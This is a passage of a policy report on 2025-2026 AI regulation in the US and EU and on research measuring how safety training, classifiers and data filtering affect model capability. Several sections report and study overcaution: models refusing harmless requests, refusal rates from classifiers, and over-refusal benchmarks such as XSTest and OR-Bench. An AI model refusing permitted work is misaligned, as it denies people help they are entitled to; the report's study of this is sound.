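As states passed their own laws, companies complained that they might have to satisfy fifty sets of rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The AI Action Plan, published that month, used financial pressure instead, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes it as threatening action against states whose AI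 rules seemed burdensome.

After Congress declined to override state AI laws in its annual defence bill, Trump signed an order against them on 11 December 2025. The order created a task force to challenge the laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives three reasons: that a patchwork of laws makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups; that some laws push companies to build ideological bias into their models; and that some states regulate business beyond their borders.

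The first reason points to a real burden, but it applies poorly to the laws on frontier models. The main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, so few start-ups will ever face them. The two laws are also similar, and a large developer could meet both reporting deadlines by following the shorter one in each case. The first reason is stronger against broader state laws that cover ordinary business software.

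Colorado's law on "algorithmic discrimination" was one of these, and the order cites it as an example of a rule that makes models perform worse. The order says the law may force models to give false results to avoid treating protected groups differently. A lender, for example, might adjust a model until it approves two groups at equal rates, even if the model then predicted repayment less accurately. That can happen, but the loss of accuracy depends on the data and the method, and some adjustments remove errors. Colorado had postponed its law until 2026, so nobody had yet measured its effect, and the order gives no figures.

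An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't cancel a state law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt since that December to override state AI laws, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

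A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 proposed that Congress override state AI laws for three years. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that, in return, leading developers would have to undergo audits twice a year. SB 1047 would have required one audit a year. Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

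The draft would have given the largest companies one set of rules, but those rules included an audit requirement that California had dropped. Relief from state laws therefore does not necessarily lower these companies' costs.

### Refusals as a defect

In the disputes over reporting and state laws, companies or officials complained about the burden of making AI safer. The Trump administration also objected to some behaviors that developers had already built into their models.

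On 23 July 2025, the day his administration published the AI Action Plan, Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when asked for facts or analysis and politically neutral, without favouring "ideological dogmas". A supplier that breaks these terms can lose its contract and may have to pay for removing the model.

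The order gives examples without naming the companies. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and America's founders, in pictures. Another refused to create images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. Developers had probably trained these models to avoid racist or stereotyped output, and as a result the models performed worse, making inaccurate pictures and refusing harmless requests.

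These faults are real, but a few striking cases don't show how often they occur. China's standard caps the share of permitted questions that a model may refuse, but the American order set no such limit. In its December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office asked suppliers mainly for documents about their models and a way for users to report bad answers, so the order has its own compliance cost. The order applies to federal purchases, but a company that sells one model to everyone may change it for all its customers.

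### The Department of War and Anthropic

The most serious clash was over limits that a developer had set deliberately. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense (renamed the Department of War that September). The two then disagreed over how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

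The department said it had no interest in either use, but a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. This is a serious argument, because commanders need to know that the systems they rely on will work, and elected governments are accountable for military decisions in a way that companies are not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could use scattered, legally available data for surveillance on a scale the law had not foreseen.

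Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, the limits had not affected a single government mission. The department published no counterexample. Its argument was about future missions and who should have the final say.

Officials had threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, the same law that Biden had used to collect safety reports. In late February 2026 Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. The label stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic therefore lost sales because of its two limits, a part of the alignment tax that tests of a model's abilities would not detect.

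The department had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge found that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security.

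On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority did not need to find that Anthropic had ever done this. Under that reasoning, a developer's ability to add refusals later can itself count as a risk to the customer.

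Anthropic said that it disagreed and was considering further review. The ruling allowed the department to continue removing Claude from its systems.

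## Europe's postponement of the AI Act, 2025 to 2026

Within months of the AI Act's entry into force in August 2024, European leaders began a campaign to simplify EU business law. They drew on a 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. According to Niestadt's summary, Draghi argued that EU laws accumulate, raise compliance costs and make it harder for new firms to enter a market. He was writing about regulation in general and could not cite experience with the AI Act's high-risk duties, because no company had to meet them yet.

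In November 2024 EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts ten "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws at once, that the Commission has proposed since February 2025. They cover subjects from farming to chemicals.

In July 2025 the heads of large European companies asked the Commission in an open letter to "stop the clock" on the AI Act. The letter came from 44 companies, including Airbus, Bosch, SAP and Siemens, according to TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*. European AI companies, including Mistral, wanted a two-year delay, but the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Four months later the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months.

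### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, on 2 August 2025. The Act states them broadly, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice that developers could follow to show they complied. It published the code on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties also bind companies that don't sign.

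The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is only for developers of models that pose a systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what such a developer has to do before putting a model on the market:

1. It writes a safety framework, which explains what level of risk it will accept and what protections it will add as models become more dangerous. It must complete the framework at least two weeks before launch and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.
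2. During development, it runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, for example whenever training has used a certain amount of computing power.
3. Before launch, it makes a full assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each kind of harm is. Independent evaluators normally test the model too.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under its own framework. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
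5. It reports to the AI Office on what it has done.

The developer does not have to wait for the AI Office's approval. Any delay comes from the assessment, mainly the fourth step, because a developer that keeps finding unacceptable risks has to keep working on the model. The two-week rule is unlikely to delay a company that already has a framework.

The code's preamble also encourages methods that reduce a specific danger while keeping useful abilities, such as preventing a model from helping with biological weapons without unduly weakening its use in medicine. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that such precision takes more technical work than cruder methods. A developer would therefore spend more on engineering to lose less capability. The preamble sets no limit on over-refusal, whereas the Chinese standard caps it at 5%.

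Developers that release frequent updates need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still valid. If a new model is "similarly safe" to one that has already met the code's requirements, they can also skip the independent evaluation, according to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that they need not publish summaries of their safety documents for such a model. A company that released a slightly cheaper version of the same model every two months might then need outside evaluators once a year instead of six times. However, the safety comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, and a new version could match the old one's scores while being easier to misuse.

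The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list also includes Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had resisted binding rules for models in 2023, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than it offers companies that prove compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Even a company that considers the code burdensome may therefore save money by signing it.

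Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reports. He also said the code would throttle AI development in Europe, but did not estimate by how much. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Meta had already complained that the Commission's work on general-purpose models was stifling innovation.

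Meta's main American rivals accepted the code's terms, which makes it hard to believe that the code was unworkable, although a company could reasonably refuse to sign a code that asked for more than the law. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that it "supports AI safety" (The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). That chapter was the one most likely to delay a launch. xAI declined the chapters on documentation and copyright.

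### From the proposal to the new law

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the duties for high-risk AI systems would begin some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or similar guidance were available, and no later than a set date. The Parliament and the member states' governments preferred fixed dates.

Negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council on 29 June. The law was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Most of the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun six days later.

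| Subject | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as lifts | From 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
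| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Governments and the Commission encourage it instead | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
| Systems for listed uses that the provider considers exempt | Provider must register them | No registration | Registration with a shorter form |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |

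Fixed dates let companies plan their spending, but if the standards are late again, the duties will take effect without them unless the EU changes the law a second time.

The postponement also affects some products after it ends. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 has to comply. The first company therefore has a reason to avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

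Medium-sized companies received permanent relief. The law creates a category of "small mid-caps", which have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm but still have fewer than 750 staff. They must also have a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Small mid-caps may use simplified technical documentation and face lower maximum fines. In June 2026 negotiators agreed to set the limit at 1,000 staff in several other EU laws, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026). The AI Act, however, refers to the earlier definition.

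The most useful change for a small developer is to the quality management system, the largest cost in the 2021 study. The new law extends the simplified version, previously open only to firms with fewer than ten staff, to all small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies. How much they save will depend on guidelines the Commission still has to write.

### New bans and unchanged duties

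From 2 December 2026, the law also bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* connects the first ban to a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot.

A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without major technical changes, and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The law gives refusal training and content filters as examples of safeguards. In practice, the ban requires providers to make their systems refuse these requests, even though the law containing it was meant to reduce burdens.

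Lawmakers drew the ban narrowly enough to limit over-refusal. It does not cover medical images, cartoonish drawings or nudity that does not depict an identifiable person. Providers may still develop the general ability to generate and edit images. But a cautious company could block some of these permitted uses by mistake, and the law does not limit how often this may happen.

The Omnibus did not postpone or relax the safety duties for general-purpose models. From 2 August 2026, as originally planned, the Commission could fine model providers for breaking them. It also strengthened the AI Office, which now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. In these cases, a large developer may save some compliance costs by dealing with one regulator instead of 27, but the AI Office can inspect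 its premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

### How the Commission estimated the savings

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that the proposed changes to the AI Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year, almost all of it for businesses. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that the wider digital package would save up to €5 billion by 2029.

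| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Ending companies' AI literacy duty | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Postponing the high-risk duties | 34% of €200 million to €600 million | €68 million to €204 million |
| Moving some supervision to the AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Relief for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × 25% of €8,000 | €2.5 million |
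| Ending registration of exempt systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |

The Commission estimated the saving from postponement using predicted rather than observed costs. It took its 2021 forecast of what the high-risk duties would cost and asked members of the AI Pact, companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early, how much more companies would pay if they had to comply without standards. It acknowledged that other evidence was limited because most of the rules did not yet apply.

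A fifth of the companies expected their costs to rise by more than 80%. Another 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. The Commission's average of 34% results from taking 80% for the top group, the middle of the range for the next two, and zero for the companies that gave no figure:

0.20 × 80% + 0.133 × 65% + 0.267 × 35% + 0.40 × 0% = 34%

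Treating a missing answer as zero makes the estimate too low. Without the companies that didn't answer, the average is 57% and the saving is €113 million to €340 million. The survey also had only 44 respondents, and the exact percentages are possible only with 15 or 30 answers to this question, so either nine or eighteen companies supplied the figures. They were predicting their costs, and companies that wanted a delay had a reason to predict high ones.

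The Commission lists this saving as recurring, but it is the extra cost of working without standards, and it disappears once the standards arrive.

The literacy estimate draws somewhat more on experience, because that duty had applied since February 2025. In the survey, 54% of respondents said the duty had cost them extra, and 36% put the amount at up to €10,000 a year. The Commission reduced the figure to €1,000 for an average company because large firms were overrepresented and many companies train their staff anyway. Both reasons are sensible, but neither explains why the figure should be €1,000. The literacy duty accounts for half to three quarters of the total estimated saving, but lawmakers kept a weaker version of it, so the final law will save less on this item than the Commission calculated.

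The estimate for small mid-caps appears to contain a mistake. The Commission started with 38,000 such companies and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that a tenth of the developers make high-risk systems. That gives about 520 companies, but the Commission's figure is 1,250. Correcting it would lower the total by only about €1.5 million.

*The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, a paper from the Jacques Delors Centre, calls the savings estimates for the digital package overly simplistic and one-sided, and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings. The estimate for the AI changes does not include the cost of harm that the high-risk duties might have prevented during the delay.

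### Explanations for the delay

The EU said it moved the dates because standards and national authorities were late. A harmonised standard turns a broad legal duty into specific tests and procedures. A company that follows it can presume that it complies, and can sometimes avoid paying an outside certifier. Without a standard, a maker of hiring software has to decide for itself how accurate the software must be, and may have to redo its tests when the standard appears.

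This explanation has good support. In the Commission's consultation, 77.5% of companies developing AI said their main difficulty was the high-risk timetable, given the late standards and guidance. The original proposal also tied the start of the duties directly to the standards. Small firms had somewhat different priorities. When the Commission consulted a panel of them, 30% were unsure which rules applied to them, and 18% had trouble getting standards or guidance. A later deadline gives small firms more time but does not clarify which rules apply to them.

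Industry pressure partly overlaps with the explanation based on late standards, which were one of the companies' main complaints, but it also accounts for changes that had little to do with standards. On 12 March 2026 several business organisations asked lawmakers to regulate AI in already regulated products through the laws for those products. The Commission had not proposed this for machinery. The final law removes machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements and requires the Commission to add equivalent ones to the machinery law by August 2028. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had also asked for fixed deadlines on the dates that lawmakers chose, but this is weaker evidence of influence because the Commission had already proposed the same dates as final deadlines.

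American pressure explains less of the law's content. The US administration objected to the code of practice and, Bertuzzi reports, accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it. But the Omnibus kept the duties for general-purpose models and gave the AI Office more power over the companies that build them, and most of the largest are American. If the administration had dictated the changes, it would probably have targeted these rules first. US pressure may still have made the Commission more willing to look accommodating, and American companies that sell high-risk systems gained from the delay, as other sellers did.

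Delays in the standards therefore best explain the new dates, and lobbying best explains several of the other changes. In both cases the complaint was about compliance costs. Lawmakers stated in the regulation that keeping the original date risked "a significant increase in implementation costs", so the claim clearly affected the rule, even though the evidence for it was mostly a forecast.

### Objections and replies

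Before the proposal, the Parliament had urged the Commission to assess the impact of all new legislation. The Commission did not assess the Omnibus separately because it considered the amendments technical. Niestadt notes that the Commission's manual requires an impact assessment whenever it can choose between policy options. A 16-month delay to the law's central duties is more than a technical correction, and the later argument over fixed or flexible dates shows that there were options to compare.

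Consumer and human rights groups objected mainly to the loss of protection. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued that the changes went far beyond targeted adjustments. Joshua Franco of Amnesty Tech warned that they would further weaken already weak transparency requirements. Other groups told the Commission that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

The Commission replied that the delay might postpone some benefits for fundamental rights but was proportionate, because applying the rules on time could be impossible in practice or extremely expensive. This reasoning is reasonable for duties that companies could not interpret without standards, but it applies poorly to duties that were already clear, such as keeping records of how a system operates. The Commission could have considered delaying only the duties that depended most on standards.

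Critics had more success with specific provisions. The Commission wanted to let developers of any AI system use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. Data protection authorities asked for strict limits, and the final law allows such use only where "strictly necessary". The Parliament's committees also insisted that companies keep some responsibility for their staff's AI literacy.

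The proposal to end registration drew the broadest opposition, from civil society groups, doctors and the data protection authorities. Registration lets regulators and the public see when a provider has decided that its own system is exempt from the high-risk duties. The Commission estimated that removing the requirement would save each company about €100. The Parliament and the Council kept it but reduced the details that providers must fill in.

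## What safety training and filters do to model performance

In several of these disputes, officials or companies claimed that safety rules would make AI less capable, but hardly any of them offered a measurement. Researchers had been publishing measurements since 2021, when Askell and colleagues concluded that modest safeguards, mainly a prompt, did not compromise the performance of large models. Later studies measured the effects of retraining models, putting filters around them or removing material from their training data.

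### Training on human feedback, 2022

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns a model that merely continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT out of GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on them.
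2. Contractors rank several answers to the same request. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their rankings.
3. The main model answers many more requests and the reward model scores each answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step lowered scores on several standard language tests, probably because the reward reflected only the answers that contractors saw. They mostly ranked answers to requests for writing and ideas, so the model could get worse at finding a fact in a passage without losing any reward.

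OpenAI's remedy was to mix in some of GPT-3's original training. With each batch of scored answers, OpenAI also trained the model to predict ordinary text, using eight text examples for every answer. The table shows scores for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). "With examples" means the prompt included some solved problems.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | RLHF with original text mixed in |
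|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2), with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Translation from French, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP), with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP), without examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Choosing a likely continuation (HellaSwag), with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

With solved examples in the prompt, mixing recovered the whole loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on translation and DROP. Without examples, it recovered only 15% of the loss on DROP. How well mixing appears to work on the same model therefore depends on whether the prompt includes solved examples.

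OpenAI also tried a stronger penalty for drifting from GPT-3. In an experiment on a small model, even 100 times the usual penalty did not restore the lost performance, which suggests that the model needed continued training on its old skills.

Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Benchmark scores fell, but classification and question answering, which many standard tests measure, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, so the product still became more useful to most of them.

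InstructGPT is weak evidence about refusals, however, because OpenAI did not train it specifically to be harmless. Anthropic trained its own models to be harmless a few weeks later. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers in ordinary conversations. In other conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Anthropic trained the reward model on both sets of choices.

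Safety training greatly lowered small models' average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. For models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, it raised the average when the prompt had no solved examples and left it about the same when the prompt had some. Tests of Python programming showed the same pattern, though the gains were modest, and adding a suitable prompt to the coding model without safety training worked slightly better.

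Bai and colleagues thought large models did better partly because they can learn something new without overwriting as much of what they already know. They also thought the comparison may have been flawed, because the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training examples resembled what the largest models would have written anyway. The format of the multiple-choice questions also favoured large models.

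A separate experiment also suggests that larger models lose less performance. The researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training the reward model. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% with 52 billion. They warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. A government that relied on such studies might overestimate how much safety training reduces the performance of a frontier developer's models.

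Another remedy needs no further training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) studies model averaging, which combines the parameters from before and after RLHF. If a parameter was 0.2 before and 0.6 after, an equal average sets it to 0.4. In the paper's theory, averaging works well when the old and new tasks are similar, because the combined model can then draw on more varied features. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, this kind of merging beat the other methods tested, but a slight loss remained.

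### Reasoning models, 2025 and 2026

Reasoning models write out their working, often at length, before they answer. Training them to do this can weaken earlier safety training, so a developer may have to repeat the safety training afterwards. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how repeating the safety training affects reasoning.

The researchers started with s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it on one of two sets of 1,000 harmful requests. The first set, DirectRefusal, pairs every request with the same short piece of reasoning and a refusal. The second, SafeChain, has long reasoning before each answer. They then tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA). They also gave each version 1,000 new harmful requests, and an automated judge counted the harmful answers.

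| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning model's average score by 49% in relative terms, and training on SafeChain lowered it by 11%. After DirectRefusal, the model scored lower on these tests than it had before it was trained to reason. The 1,000 DirectRefusal examples all contain the same short thought, so training on them probably taught the model to stop reasoning early.

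These figures are closer to a worst case than to normal practice. The safety training included no mathematics or science to maintain those skills, whereas InstructGPT's training included ordinary text for that purpose. Some of the differences are also based on few questions. SafeChain's ten-point loss on AIME24, for example, is three problems out of 30.

Huang and colleagues repeated the science test on two other models. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score by only one point, perhaps because a larger DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning in a style similar to the smaller model's own. But the DeepSeek model's share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On the other model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered the score by eight points, and the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

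The researchers concluded that a trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable. The LIMO result doesn't support this, because the model lost ability without becoming safer. SafeChain had also reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests. Poorly matched training data explains these results at least as well as an unavoidable trade-off does.

The researchers also had a broad idea of harm. One question they treated as harmful asks what "the f word" is in Spanish. A model that declines to answer scores as safer, though a language student would call that over-refusal.

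Researchers have since tried to make models safer without weakening their reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reviews several attempts. One method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse. Another study found that safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning ability, so brevity alone can't explain the damage from DirectRefusal.

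*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats the loss as a kind of forgetting. Training works by repeatedly calculating a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to improve performance on some set of examples. The method uses one gradient for the safety examples, *s*, and one for a reference set of general text, *r*. In its simplest form, this kind of projection replaces *s* with:

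*s* − [(*s* · *r*) ÷ (*r* · *r*)] × *r*

The subtraction removes the part of the safety update that would affect the model's performance on the general text. Suppose a model had only two parameters, and its general knowledge depended entirely on the second. If safety training called for changing both, the formula would keep the change to the first and cancel the change to the second. The protection is approximate and holds only for small updates and for abilities that the general text exercises.

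*SAVeR²*, a paper from November 2026, describes a three-stage training method meant to improve safety without reducing general ability. The model first practises reasoning about safety. The researchers then select training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally reward the model for answers that they can check automatically.

Developers can also start earlier, by adding synthetic text to the model's original training data to improve how it later behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that this had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. Adding text is also easier than adopting a new training algorithm.

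Some evidence suggests that safety training need not change much of a model. *EvalSafetyGap* reviews studies suggesting that certain kinds of training alter refusals more readily than knowledge and reasoning. Researchers have traced refusals in particular models to a few identifiable components. If this holds more widely, a careful method could change refusals and leave most other abilities alone, but the survey cautions that the evidence covers only selected models.

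### What classifiers cost

A safeguard classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or redirects those it classifies as dangerous. It doesn't change the main model, so it can't erase anything that model has learned. However, it blocks some harmless requests and takes computing power to run.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic ran its safety classifiers on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, its public chatbot, and the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. Since nearly all ordinary conversations are harmless, most of the added refusals were probably mistakes. At the same rate, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more of them.

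The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model, even though Anthropic had limited the increase by building them from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they protected. For a company serving millions of users, a permanent increase of this size is a large expense, and it could matter more than the refusals.

The next version checks traffic in two stages. A cheap test examines everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier, so the average cost is:

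cost of the first check + (share passed on × cost of the second check)

Suppose the first check adds 1% to the cost of an answer, the second adds 24%, and 5% of exchanges reach the second. The average increase is then 1% + (0.05 × 24%), or 2.2%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four designs, including a reconstruction of the older system. The design Anthropic chose for production begins with a linear probe, a simple calculation on signals the main model already produces. It used the least compute and was the hardest to defeat, and the researchers called its refusal rate acceptable. They measured each system's refusal rate during its first week of service. If the systems ran in different weeks, differences in what users asked could have affected the comparison.

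How much a classifier limits a model's usefulness also depends on how much it covers. In June 2026, Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests sent to its new model, Claude Fable 5, to an older, weaker model. Even a very accurate classifier will hinder biologists if its instructions cover most of biology.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous facts. Ouyang and colleagues mention an early example from 2021, in which researchers removed documents associated with harmful phrases. The resulting model produced less harmful text but was slightly worse at predicting language in general.

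*Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a more selective filter to remove material related to biological threats. The filter first checks each document against a list of suspicious terms. Documents that contain two or fewer of the terms stay in the training data without further checks. The remaining 8.42% of the main collection, which is the most the filter can remove, goes to a classifier trained partly on documents labelled by experts. The classifier tries to separate dangerous material from ordinary biology.

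The researchers conclude that filtering can prevent a model from acquiring the capabilities it targets. They count filtering as a success only if the model also keeps about as much general knowledge as an unfiltered one. A general test may not reveal every loss, though. If the classifier wrongly removed papers on vaccine design, the model's score on a broad knowledge test with only a few questions on the subject would hardly change.

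How much harmless material a filter removes depends partly on the size of the unit it filters. China's standard requires providers to reject a whole source if more than 5% of a sample breaks the rules, while *Deep Ignorance* rejects single documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes single tokens, or word fragments. In principle, such a filter could remove a few dangerous sentences from a long virology review and leave the rest.

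Much of the knowledge in fields such as virology is useful for both medicine and weapons. According to the paper, filtering is hard to get right in these cases but safer than relying on safeguards added after training. The paper suggests that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users.

That arrangement would probably require a second, expensive training run, because the company can't simply restore the missing knowledge. With classifiers, it can train one model and relax the checks for approved customers. Filtering, however, adds nothing to the cost of each answer, and it works for open-weight models, whose users don't have to run the developer's classifiers.

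### Tests of over-refusal

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two widely used tests. XSTest contains 250 safe requests written by hand. Its results suggest that models often react to a word instead of its meaning, so a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. OR-Bench contains 80,000 harmless requests that look harmful, divided into ten categories.

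Scores from these tests are hard to compare across papers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 requests from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. An AI judge labels each response as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count toward the refusal rate. The paper gives the two tests equal weight, so a model that refused 10% of the OR-Bench requests and 20% of the XSTest requests would score 15%. Pooling all 1,176 requests would give the same model about 12%.

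A low refusal rate isn't necessarily good, since a model that answers everything scores 0%. China's standard therefore pairs its 5% cap with questions that a model must refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on 141 biological research requests, uses a similar check. It also gives every model 15 requests with no legitimate research framing, five times each, and expects a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of them. The researchers argue that the refusal rate on research requests, used alone, misranks frontier models.

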